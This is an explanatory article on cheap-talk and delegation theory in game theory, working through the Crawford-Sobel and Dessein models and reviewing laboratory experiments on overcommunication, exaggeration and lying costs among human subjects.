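# Laboratory tests of cheap-talk and delegation theory

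## What do the theories of advice and delegation predict?

Cheap-talk theory and delegation theory are related branches of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Both deal with a person who has to make a decision and a second person who knows more about it but wants a somewhat different outcome. Cheap-talk theory is about how much the first person can learn by asking the second, and delegation theory is about when the first person does better to let the second decide. Economists worked out the main results between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, and experimenters have tested them since the 1990s on volunteers who play for money.

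A manager has to set next month's output at a factory, but the head of the plant knows how strong demand is and she does not. At any level of demand, he would produce a little more than she would. She can ask him for a forecast and set the output herself, but he has a reason to inflate the forecast, and she knows it. Or she can let him set the output, which will then follow demand but always be a little more than she wants. She loses something either way, and the theory is a way of working out which loss is smaller.

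In the advice game, the plant head (the *sender*) sends a message, and the manager (the *receiver*) then chooses an action. When the manager considers letting the plant head decide, she is the *principal* and he is the *agent*. His *bias* is the distance between the action he wants and the action she would want if she knew what he knows. *Cheap talk* means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and that the receiver cannot check before she decides.

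### What a biased sender can get across

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the advice problem its standard form. In the most familiar version, the state of the world is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees x and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action a, also a number. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state, (a − x)². The sender's loss is (a − (x + b))², so he always wants an action higher than the receiver's ideal by the bias b. Both know b. The set-up used here is from Ottaviani (2000), *The Economics of Advice*, a draft on the regulation of financial advisers that solves this version for both advice and delegation.

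A receiver who learns nothing should choose 0.5, the middle of the range. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with zero if she learned the state exactly.

The receiver cannot learn the state exactly, however small the sender's bias b. Suppose he always told the truth and she always believed him. In state 0 he wants the action b. An honest report gets him the action 0 and a loss of b², while reporting "the state is b" gets him exactly what he wants, so he lies. Discounting his reports by a fixed amount does not help her. If she can translate every message back into one exact state, by whatever code, then in state x he will send the message that translates into x + b. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.

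At the other extreme, there is always a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither has any reason to change, because the messages contain no useful information and the receiver would ignore informative ones too.

In other equilibria, between these two, the sender tells part of what he knows. Crawford and Sobel proved that in all of these the sender divides the range of states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a flaw in the original proof and confirmed the theorem.) To see why the sender uses intervals, suppose the receiver responds to one message with a low action and to another with a high one. The sender prefers whichever action is nearer to x + b, so as x rises, his preference switches only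 once, from the low action to the high one. The states in which he sends a given message therefore form an interval.

The position of the cuts follows from the sender who sits exactly on one of them. Call three neighbouring cut points p, q and r. When the receiver hears that the state is between p and q, she chooses the midpoint, (p + q)/2, and when she hears that it is between q and r she chooses (q + r)/2. A sender whose state is exactly q must be indifferent between these two actions, because otherwise senders just beside him would cross over to the other message. He is indifferent when the action he wants, q + b, lies halfway between them:

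q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

r − q = (q − p) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages become vaguer towards the top of the range, the direction in which the sender wants to exaggerate. A claim that the state is high is believable only if it is imprecise enough that a sender in a middling state who made it would get a higher action than he wants.

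This also limits how many intervals fit. With n intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2n(n − 1)b, which must be less than 1. Two intervals are possible only if the bias is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. When the bias is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

When two or more intervals fit, the game has several equilibria, since the players could also settle on fewer intervals or on babbling. The *most informative equilibrium* is the one with the most intervals. Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer it to all the others, which is partly why Crawford and Sobel recommended it as the prediction. It has become the usual benchmark in experiments. Subjects who reveal less than the benchmark may be playing another equilibrium, but no equilibrium of this game fits the behavior of subjects who reveal more.

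If b = 0.1, at most two intervals fit. Their lengths must differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7, with the cut at 0.3. The sender says in effect "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender in state 0.3 wants the action 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A cut at 0.5 would give the receiver more information, but it is not an equilibrium. The receiver would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a sender in state 0.45, who wants 0.55, would claim to be in the upper half.

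The average loss within an interval is its squared length divided by 12, and the probability that the state falls in an interval equals its length. The receiver's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Talk reduces her expected loss by 63% compared with knowing nothing.

The sender does not gain either. On average the receiver's action equals the state, so his bias does not shift her decisions upwards and only destroys information that both could have used. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that in any such equilibrium the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b². Here the sender's loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if he could commit to telling the truth.

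### What the principal gains by handing over the decision

Under *full delegation*, the principal lets the agent choose any action. He chooses x + b in every state x, so her loss is always b². At b = 0.1 her loss is 0.010, about a third of what it is when she asks him for advice and decides herself.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this is no accident of the numbers. A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to communicate with him, as long as their conflict is not too large compared with her uncertainty. In the uniform version the result is even cleaner: as Ottaviani states it, full delegation beats talk whenever talk can be informative at all. The principal's loss with n intervals is

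1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

With two intervals, the second term equals b², the entire loss from delegating, before the first term is added. With more intervals, the second term is larger than b².

The loss from cheap talk is largest relative to the loss from delegation when the bias is small. The loss from delegation shrinks with the square of the bias, while the loss from talk shrinks only in proportion to the bias. At b = 0.01, seven intervals fit, and the principal loses about 0.0033 with cheap talk and 0.0001 with delegation.

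A principal can gain by giving up the power to correct an agent's mistakes, because that power distorts the agent's advice. As long as she keeps the decision, she will use what he tells her to choose her own preferred action, and he shades his messages because he knows this. He has no further reason to hide anything once she has given the decision away, provided she cannot overrule him. If the manager can revise the output figure after the plant head has set it, the plant head's figure is only another message. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

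Delegation can also be partial. In work that goes back to 1977 and includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, Bengt Holmström posed a more general problem, in which the principal chooses a set of permitted actions and the agent then picks the one he likes best. This is called *restricted delegation*. For an agent who always wants to go too high, the natural restriction is a cap, and in the uniform version the best cap is 1 − b. The agent takes the action he wants if it is below the cap, and in higher states he takes the cap itself. The best cap equals the average of the states in which it binds, because the principal is in effect choosing a single action for all of those states.

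At b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9. In states up to 0.8 the agent chooses x + 0.1, which gives the principal a loss of 0.01 and contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0080 to her expected loss. In states from 0.8 to 1 the action is 0.9, which adds about 0.0007. Her total expected loss is about 0.0087, against 0.0100 without the cap. In general the cap reduces her expected loss by 4b³/3, so it helps little when the bias is small but much more when it is large.

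Earlier work had shown that no other fixed rule does better than a cap. Goltsman and colleagues also considered rules with an element of chance, in which the agent's report leads to a lottery over actions, and proved that the cap is still the best.

The table gives the principal's expected loss at several levels of bias. Deciding without any information costs her 0.0833 in every row.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Loss with talk | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
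|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

At a bias of 0.27, the principal should not believe anything the agent tells her, but she still does better letting him decide than deciding without him. Full delegation becomes worse than an uninformed decision only when the bias exceeds about 0.289. If she caps his decision, delegation keeps some value until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5, which leaves the agent no useful freedom.

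### Where the ranking fails

Dessein's ranking depends on the principal knowing the bias. Ottaviani considers a principal who knows its size but not its direction: the agent wants either b more or b less than she does, with equal probability. Her loss under full delegation is still b², but talk works much better than when she knows the direction. If b is 0.1 and the agent names 0.6 as the action he wants, the state is equally likely to be 0.5, with him leaning upwards, or 0.7, with him leaning downwards. Her best action is therefore the 0.6 he asked for. Since she will do what he asks, he has no reason to distort his request. She departs from it only near the ends of the range, and her expected loss is 0.0087, the same as under the best restricted delegation.

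This result holds so cleanly only when the principal is unsure of the direction of the agent's bias. Ottaviani conjectures that if the principal knows the bias is upward and is unsure only of its size, delegation is still better when the bias is small. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) also added uncertainty about the bias to Crawford and Sobel's model, and found cases in which the principal should keep control and ask for advice.

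If the agent is only partly informed, delegation still beats talk whenever talk is informative, at least in the simplest model. Ottaviani assumes that the agent's information is exactly right with probability t and pure noise otherwise, and that the agent cannot tell which. Delegation gets worse because he sometimes acts on noise, but talk gets worse too because each interval has to be longer than the last by 4b/t. Partial information does change whether delegation beats leaving the agent out altogether. At b = 0.1, t must be above about 0.35 for full delegation to beat an uninformed decision.

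For a real reversal, the gap in the agent's knowledge has to be of another kind. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point to models in which the agent sees only one of two things that matter to the decision. In other models they cite, the principal has information of her own, which goes unused if she delegates. Talk beats delegation in some of these cases. They add that either can do better when the bias depends on the state, so that the two sides agree in some circumstances and clash in others. This last case matters for several experiments.

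The agent may also have to gather information before advising or deciding. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2016) study an expert who chooses how much to learn about his own interests and how much about the decision-maker's. He learns only about his own interests if he will make the decision himself, but also learns about hers if he has to persuade her.

### How experimenters test these predictions

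Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone can observe an adviser's bias or what he knew when he spoke, so experimenters create both. A computer draws the state and shows it only to the sender. A payoff schedule, which everyone sees, creates the bias by setting how much money each player earns for every combination of state and action.

Most experiments use a few states and actions instead of a continuous range. Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, which shares its title with Crawford and Sobel's paper, gives an example with three equally likely states. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

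| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

In state 2 the sender wants the receiver to believe the state is 1, and in state 3 he wants her to believe it is 2, but not 1. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, as in the continuous model. In one equilibrium, he sends one message in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. The receiver takes action 1 after the first message and action 3 after the second. She earns 7 on average, compared with 8 if she knew the state and about 4.3 if she knew nothing.

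In the same table, the receiver would earn less from delegation than from talk. The sender would choose action 1 in states 1 and 2 and action 2 in state 3, giving her an average of 6. Dessein's ranking of delegation above talk holds for small biases when states and actions are finely graded. In a game with three options, a "small" bias may be a whole step, so experimenters have to work out the benchmark for each game they use.

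The theory describes two people who meet once, but people who play an unfamiliar game only once may not understand it. Experimenters usually compromise by having subjects play many rounds and randomly rematching them after each one, generally anonymously. Subjects gain experience of the game, but a sender cannot build a reputation for honesty with one receiver and exploit it later. Experimenters also need to control the number of messages, because Goltsman and colleagues show that several rounds of back-and-forth can achieve more than a single message, at least for small biases.

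Paying subjects controls only part of what they care about. Blume and colleagues concede that their approach omits the many psychological and moral motives that affect communication, and they quote Adam Smith on the shame of telling a falsehood. A sender who is more honest than the benchmark allows may therefore have misjudged the game, or he may have understood it and disliked lying.

The theory makes two kinds of prediction, and an experiment can support one while refuting the other. A point prediction gives a number. In the uniform game, the correlation between the state and the receiver's action should be 0.79 at a bias of 0.1, 0.52 at a bias of 0.2, and zero at 0.3. The directional prediction is only that the correlation falls as the bias grows. If subjects produced correlations of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, they would confirm the directional prediction even though every point prediction was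 wrong. Blume and colleagues are particularly interested in the directional prediction. It is less demanding, since it can hold even if all the subjects are somewhat more honest, or more trusting, than the model assumes.

The two sorts of prediction are harder to separate for delegation. The claim that a principal should delegate at b = 0.1 assumes that she would lose 0.031 by relying on talk instead. If senders reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, keeping the decision is a smaller mistake, or none if they are honest enough. To match full delegation at that bias, messages would have to remove 88% of her initial loss, compared with 63% in equilibrium.

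The experiments test three predictions.

1. Senders reveal less as their bias grows, and at no bias do they reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Anything above that ceiling is *overcommunication*, which experimenters have found again and again.
2. Principals hand the decision over when the bias is known and small, and keep it when the bias is large compared with their own uncertainty. A principal who keeps it although the equilibrium benchmark favours delegating is *under-delegating*, and many laboratory principals do.
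3. Principals who delegate leave the agent fewer options as his bias grows.

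## How much do biased senders reveal, and does it fall as the bias grows?

Senders in laboratory experiments reveal less as their bias grows, a result found repeatedly since the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's model in 1995. The theory predicts this trend much better than it predicts how much senders reveal at a given bias or how receivers use that information.

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran that first test in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The state and the receiver's action were each a number from 1 to 4. The sender could name one number or several neighbouring ones, such as "2 or 3", so he could report an interval, as the theory predicts. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds in changing pairs and kept their roles. The experimenters varied the gap between senders' and receivers' preferences from one treatment to the next.

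As preferences diverged, messages became less informative and the action matched the state less often. The drop in matching was weak between neighbouring levels of bias and considerably stronger between levels further apart. The most informative equilibrium did not explain the results, although senders' messages resembled the ones it predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim describe the support for equilibrium as mixed, with several equilibria fitting the data when the bias was low and none when it was higher.

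One reason for this muddle is that there were only four possible states. A receiver who learns nothing faces an average state of 2.5, so 2 and 3 are equally good guesses. If she chooses 2 when the message says 2 and 3 when it says 3, she responds to those messages exactly as a receiver who believes everything would, and an experimenter cannot tell babbling from full honesty half of the time. Each pair also met three times, which gave the sender some reason to protect his reputation.

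### A game with sharper predictions

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, raised both objections and designed a game to avoid them. (Their figures below are those of the October 2003 working paper; the journal version followed in 2006.) The state s is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability, and the action a is any whole number from 1 to 9. The even numbers are there so that a receiver who thinks the state is either 1 or 3 can choose 2. The bias is d, and the two players earn, in points:

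receiver: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

A receiver who misses the state by one loses 10 points, by two about 26, and by four about 70. Cai and Wang raised the distance to the power 1.4 as a compromise. They wanted mistakes to matter, but if they had squared the distance, a sender with a bias of 4 could have ended a single round with −1,330 points and never recovered.

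They chose four values of the bias, one for each kind of equilibrium that the game can have.

| Bias d | What the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact state | Matches it |
| 1.2 | Whether the state is in {1, 3} or {5, 7, 9} | Chooses 2 or 7 |
| 2 | Whether the state is 1 or one of {3, 5, 7, 9} | Chooses 1 or 6 |
| 4 | Nothing (babbling) | Always chooses 5 |

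Full honesty is possible at d = 0.5, unlike in the continuous model, because the states are two apart. A sender in state 1 wants the action 1.5. The truth gets him 1 and the smallest lie gets him 3, so he tells the truth. At d = 2, full honesty breaks down because a sender in state 3 wants 5 and would claim 5 if the receiver believed him. The sender can still reveal whether the state is 1, because in that state he wants 3, which is closer to 1 than to 6, the average of the other four states. At d = 4, a sender in state 1 wants 5, so he would rather be taken for a sender in one of the other states. Babbling is the only equilibrium once d exceeds 2.5. Five states spaced two apart cover a range of 10, so this limit is a quarter of the range, as in the continuous model.

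The subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, sat at computer terminals. No subject played the same partner twice, and they all knew this. The computer reassigned the roles of sender and receiver every round, so each subject played both. Both players could see the full payoff table on the screen, and after each round both learned the state, the message, the action and what each had earned.

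The sender could choose one of the five numbers or any set of them. If he chose a set, the computer drew one number from it at random. The receiver always saw a single number, in a message like "The number I received is 9", and the screen reminded her that it might have come from a random draw. The three main sessions produced 580 plays at d = 4 and 390 at d = 2, but only 70 at each of the two smaller biases.

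### Predicted and actual correlations

Cai and Wang measured how closely messages followed the state, how closely actions followed messages, and how closely actions followed the state. The prediction in each pair of columns comes from the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias d | State and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | State and action: predicted | Actual |
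|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.924 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.542 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

All three actual correlations fall with each increase in bias, as predicted, but subjects responded less sharply than the theory implies. Between d = 0.5 and d = 1.2, the predicted correlation between state and message falls by a quarter, while the actual one hardly changes.

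Senders' messages followed the state more closely than predicted at d = 1.2, 2 and 4, and all three differences are statistically significant. Receivers also followed messages more closely than predicted at those biases, although the difference at d = 1.2 could be chance. Cai and Wang warn that these tests may overstate significance, because the same people produced many of the observations. At d = 0.5, the theory predicts perfect honesty and perfect trust, so people could only fall short of the prediction, and they did so slightly.

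At the middle biases, the predicted correlation between state and message depends on how senders word their messages, which the theory does not specify. Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that players can support the same outcome with many different uses of messages. Cai and Wang assumed that a sender who wants to say "3, 5, 7 or 9" lets the computer draw one of those numbers, which adds noise to the message. If all such senders said "9", while the sender in state 1 said "1", the receiver would learn just as much, but the predicted correlation at d = 2 would be 0.707 instead of 0.500. A similar change at d = 1.2 would raise it from 0.750 to 0.866. The actual correlations, 0.734 at d = 2 and 0.896 at d = 1.2, are only slightly above these higher predictions.

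The firm evidence of overcommunication in this experiment comes from the largest bias, d = 4, where no such doubt arises. Babbling is the only equilibrium there, so the message should be unrelated to the state whatever words the sender uses, but the actual correlation between them was 0.391.

Experiments in this field typically find that the theory predicts the direction of effects correctly but not their levels. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) review 25 years of experiments. They report support for the prediction that diverging preferences reduce the information transmitted, but little or none for the theory's main prediction about messages and actions.

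### Why more candid messages did not mean better decisions

When d was 1.2 or 2 in Cai and Wang's work, senders were more informative than predicted and receivers relied on them more than predicted, yet the receivers' actions followed the state less closely than in equilibrium. Summaries usually report the overcommunication but leave out how closely actions followed the state.

In equilibrium, a receiver ignores differences between numbers that mean the same thing. At d = 2 she chooses 6 whether she reads "3" or "9", because she learns from either only that the state is not 1. The sender's random choice of number therefore does not lower her payoff. In the laboratory, receivers responded to the number itself, and different senders used the same number in different ways, so a receiver might believe an inflated report or discount a truthful one.

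Errors of this kind add up over the two steps from state to message and from message to action. If the receiver's action depends on the state only through the message, and the relations are roughly linear, the correlation between state and action should be about the state-message correlation times the message-action correlation. That product is 0.83 at d = 1.2, 0.58 at d = 2 and 0.21 at d = 4, and the actual correlations between state and action were 0.83, 0.62 and 0.21.

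The shortfall is statistically significant at the 5% level for d = 2 but not for d = 1.2. Cai and Wang also ran a session in which the exponent was 1.2, so that mistakes reduced payoffs less, and in which senders could send a message such as "7 or 9" as it stood, without a random draw. In that session, the correlation between state and action was higher than predicted, at 0.895 for d = 1.2 and 0.755 for d = 2. Because they made both changes at once, their separate effects are unknown.

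In another session they lowered the exponent to 1 and gave senders a signal that was the true state with 90% probability and a random number otherwise. They wanted to know whether receivers trust senders merely because senders are experts, in which case receivers should trust less expert senders less. Messages and actions looked much as before. The correlation between signal and action was 0.832 at d = 1.2, again below the benchmark, and 0.769 at d = 2, above it. Across all three data sets, messages were consistently more informative than the benchmark at the middle biases, while decisions were sometimes better than the benchmark and sometimes worse.

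### Who gained and who lost

The payoffs look much more like a success for the theory.

| Bias d | Senders: predicted | Actual | Receivers: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 106.21 | 99.08 | 110.00 | 101.79 |
| 1.2 | 89.52 | 88.76 | 95.44 | 93.54 |
| 2 | 72.37 | 75.03 | 87.38 | 83.69 |
| 4 | 29.46 | 36.89 | 71.59 | 65.84 |

Both sides earned less as the bias grew. Most of the average payoffs are within a few points of what the most informative equilibrium predicts, but the correlations show that the subjects were not playing it. At d = 4, senders gained at the receivers' expense, earning 7.43 points more than predicted while receivers earned 5.75 less, so the average over both sides stayed close to the prediction.

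A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have earned 71.59 points per round whether the bias was moderate (d = 2) or large (d = 4). Actual receivers earned 83.69 at d = 2, about 12 points more, and 65.84 at d = 4, nearly 6 points less.

The messages at d = 4 contained useful information. Cai and Wang calculated how much receivers would have earned by responding in different ways to the senders' actual messages in the longest session, in which everyone played at that bias. Taking every message at face value would have earned a receiver 58.16 points on average. The best possible response would have earned 76.56, about 5 points more than ignoring the messages, but it required discounting them heavily, such as choosing 6 on hearing "9" and 4 on hearing "7". On average, receivers used the messages too poorly to gain anything from them.

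This loss depends on how much a bad decision reduces earnings. In the session with an exponent of 1.2, receivers at d = 4 earned about as much by listening as they would have by always choosing 5 (80.48 against 79.70). The same was true with noisy signals and an exponent of 1 (86.50 against 86.00).

In an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999), summarised by Blume, Lai and Lim, sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers had to bid without knowing. The conflict of interest was so large that theory predicted no credible talk and no trade. Trade increased when sellers could make claims about quality, mainly because buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth.

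### How senders exaggerate

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model reports only a range, but the senders in Cai and Wang's game mostly took the true number and added to it.

A sender who expects the receiver to do as he says should add the bias to the state and name the action he wants, s + d. At d = 4 he would say "5" in state 1, "7" in state 3 and "9" in the three higher states, since 9 is the highest number he can send. The messages show clear traces of this. When the message was "5", the true state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. When it was "7", the most common state was 3. The following table covers all 580 plays at d = 4.

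| Message | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.76 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6.61 |

More than half of all messages were "9", but the lower messages were informative. After any lower number, the average state was well below 5, and the receiver did well to choose a low action. The frequency of "9" alone would be compatible with babbling, since senders in every state could send the same empty message.

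Exaggerating by a fixed amount is a poor way to hide information. If every sender added 4, a receiver could subtract 4 from a report of "5" or "7" and know the state exactly. The only states she couldn't tell apart would be the three reported as "9". If senders reported an interval instead, she couldn't recover the exact state by subtracting. Senders who inflate an exact number therefore reveal more than theory allows, even when they are trying to mislead.

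Part of the preference for single numbers may come from the design, since the main sessions turned even a deliberately vague message into one number. When Cai and Wang let senders transmit messages such as "7 or 9" unchanged, 157 of 496 messages (about a third) were vague, and the rest still named a single number. Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment, as described by Blume, Lai and Lim, gave senders a third version of the choice. The state was a whole number between −100 and 100, and senders could send anything from −150 to 150, so they could exaggerate beyond the largest possible state. Senders again consistently exaggerated.

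### The shift in the average decision

Receivers discounted the messages they read, but not enough. On reading "9" at d = 4, they chose 6.61 on average. After every message except "1", the average action was above the average state. In equilibrium, a sender's bias does not shift the average decision, so the receiver's average action in Cai and Wang's game should be 5, the average of the possible states. At d = 2, for example, she should choose 1 a fifth of the time and 6 otherwise.

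*A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game*, a reanalysis of Cai and Wang's experiment, tests this prediction, which they had not examined. It finds that the average action moved in all versions of the experiment, so senders could systematically fool receivers. At d = 4, Cai and Wang's frequencies give an average action of about 5.6, while the states the computer drew averaged about 4.9, so senders got a shift of roughly 0.6 rather than the 4 they wanted.

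The proposed explanation is that people underestimate how strategic others are. The reanalysis also argues that real journalists should be able to sway their readers significantly in the same way. That is a conjecture about a very different setting. Readers choose among many sources and may know little about a journalist's leanings, whereas each of Cai and Wang's receivers had one source and knew its exact bias.

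In theory, receivers should have chosen 5 whatever the state. They chose 4.67 on average when the state was 1 and 6.07 when it was 9, so a difference of 8 in the state moved the decision by 1.4. Compared with a constant choice of 5, senders gained nothing in the lowest state and most in the highest.

### Thirty-one rounds without learning

To test whether subjects simply needed more practice, Cai and Wang had 32 people play 31 rounds at d = 4, so that everyone met everyone else exactly once. They chose this bias because behavior was furthest from equilibrium there and players lost the most by misjudging an opponent. They also paid generously, at a dollar for every 50 points.

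The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds, rose to 0.47 in rounds 16 to 20 and ended at 0.34. Only the first block of rounds differed significantly from the last, and it was closer to equilibrium. The correlation between message and action was 0.50 at the start and 0.56 at the end. Receivers earned an average of 67.76 points in the first five rounds and 61.60 in the last six, although always choosing 5 would have earned them 71.59 throughout. The payoff differences were not significant, so receivers probably did not get worse, but they did not improve.

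Cai and Wang leave open whether people would learn over a longer period. Their subjects also had little to learn from, since each saw only the results of his own games and never played the same opponent twice.

Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle had given their subjects more help in *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (2001). Six senders and six receivers played for 60 rounds, meeting each opponent about ten times, and everyone received information about how the senders were behaving as a group. Cai and Wang note that senders became more guarded and receivers less gullible. Play still did not settle at an equilibrium in every game.

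These experimenters varied the pattern of interests instead of a single number. There were three states and five actions. In some treatments the messages were the numbers 1 to 5, which also labelled the actions, so each message amounted to a recommendation. Every group first played 20 rounds of a game in which the sender was best off revealing every state. Each group then played 40 rounds of one of three other games. In one, the fully honest equilibrium was the sender's favourite in two states. In another, it was his favourite in only one state, and in the third, it didn't exist. In all three of these games, the sender's interests suggested that he would reveal whether the state was 3 but obscure the difference between states 1 and 2.

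Blume, Lai and Lim report that senders tended to do this, more cleanly when messages had an obvious meaning than when they were arbitrary symbols. In the game with the sharpest conflict, senders also revealed information that no equilibrium allows them to reveal. A sender in state 2 preferred to be mistaken for one in state 1, which should have made any claim to be in state 1 worthless. Senders in state 2 often made that false claim, but at other times they openly asked for their own favourite action. In the last five of the 40 rounds, receivers still gave senders in state 1 what they wanted every time. Some receivers even followed recommendations that revealed a state in which following them was a mistake. The experimenters called this "sucker behavior".

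### A replication in Taiwan

Most of the early evidence came from students at American universities. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated one of the later experiments with 118 students at National Taiwan University. States, messages and actions all ran from 1 to 5, and the bias in each round was 0, 1 or 2. Subjects lost twice as many points for mistakes as in Cai and Wang's main sessions, and they kept the same role throughout. The most informative equilibrium separates state 1 from the other four at a bias of 1 and conveys no information (babbling) at a bias of 2.

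The rounds without bias show whether people misreport or disbelieve because the game confuses them, a check that Cai and Wang's game lacks. If confusion were the cause, they should do so in these rounds too, but senders named a false number in only 8 of 245 cases, and receivers departed from the message in only 4. The distortions at higher biases therefore come from the conflict of interest.

At a bias of 1, the most common messages were one or two steps above the true state. At a bias of 2, senders chose messages at or near "5" in more of the states, which brought them closer to babbling, though they didn't reach it. Receivers who read "5" chose 3.4 on average, compared with 3 in the babbling equilibrium. As in Los Angeles, senders exaggerated, and they revealed less when the bias was larger. In nearly every state, most senders chose the most profitable or second most profitable message,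 given how receivers responded.

Hsieh and Wang also had the same people play a shorter version with only three states, where a bias of 1 is enough to make babbling the only equilibrium. Behavior was closer to the prediction, with more senders exaggerating as far as the scale allowed. Hsieh and Wang attribute this to the simpler game, which leaves fewer steps of reasoning between an honest report and the highest possible one. But subjects always played the three-state game after 20 rounds of the longer one, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

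## Why do senders reveal more than equilibrium allows?

Economists have two main explanations for overcommunication. Senders may dislike lying, or they may care only about money but expect receivers to be more trusting than they would be in equilibrium. A third approach adds random error to the equilibrium itself. All three fit the laboratory data fairly well. The most direct comparison, *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022), favours mistaken expectations over dislike of lying, although some of its figures are compatible with a larger role for honesty than its conclusion suggests.

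### Putting a price on lying

In Crawford and Sobel's model, sending a false message does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a *lying cost*, a loss that the sender bears for stating something false, whatever the receiver then does. This loss grows at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth. A number k sets its weight, and with k = 0 the game is ordinary cheap talk. Outside the laboratory, the cost may come from the risk of an audit or the work of doctoring the accounts. In an anonymous experiment without penalties, it has to come from a personal dislike of lying.

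The easiest case to solve has no highest or lowest state. The sender reports a number m, and his loss is

(a − (x + b))² + k(m − x)²

Suppose all senders add the same amount c to the truth, and receivers know this and subtract it. A sender in state x who reports m then gets the action m − c. He exaggerates up to the point where a little more would cost him exactly what it gains:

(m − c − x − b) + k(m − x) = 0

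The receivers are right about him only if he too reports m = x + c. Substituting this gives c = b/k.

With a bias of 0.1 and a lying-cost parameter of k = 0.5, every sender reports the state plus 0.2, and the receiver subtracts 0.2 and learns the state exactly. The sender gains nothing from exaggerating, but he would do worse by telling the truth, because the receiver would take a truthful report of 0.5 to mean 0.3. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved that when the range of states is unlimited, full revelation is possible however small the lying cost.

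Kartik shows that full revelation fails at any lying cost when the scale has a maximum, as laboratory scales do. Senders in low states still reveal their state through inflated reports, but senders in high states run out of larger numbers and crowd onto the highest messages, especially when the lying cost is low. Cai and Wang's senders behaved much like this, crowding onto "9" when the bias was 4.

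Cai and Wang's receivers fit Kartik's model less well. In its equilibrium, receivers know how much senders inflate their messages and fully correct for it, so senders do not mislead them on average. In the experiment, receivers corrected too little. A dislike of lying can explain why messages contain more information than the standard cheap-talk equilibrium allows, but not why receivers trust them too much.

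Trusting receivers alone can create a kind of lying cost. If some receivers choose whatever number they hear, a sender who exaggerates by more than his bias gets a higher action from them than he wants. His best report to them is x + b, so he has a selfish reason to limit his exaggeration. Kartik's model also covers this case, so a sender's restraint is not in itself evidence that he has moral objections to lying.

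### Do people give up money to be honest?

The best-known evidence that senders reveal more than equilibrium allows is Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, *Deception*. As Lafky and colleagues summarise it, Gneezy found that subjects held back from lying partly because of the harm to the person deceived. Subjects were also less willing to take the selfish option if they had to lie to get it than if they could get it without lying, even though the payments to both people were the same in each case. Concern for the other person cannot explain this difference.

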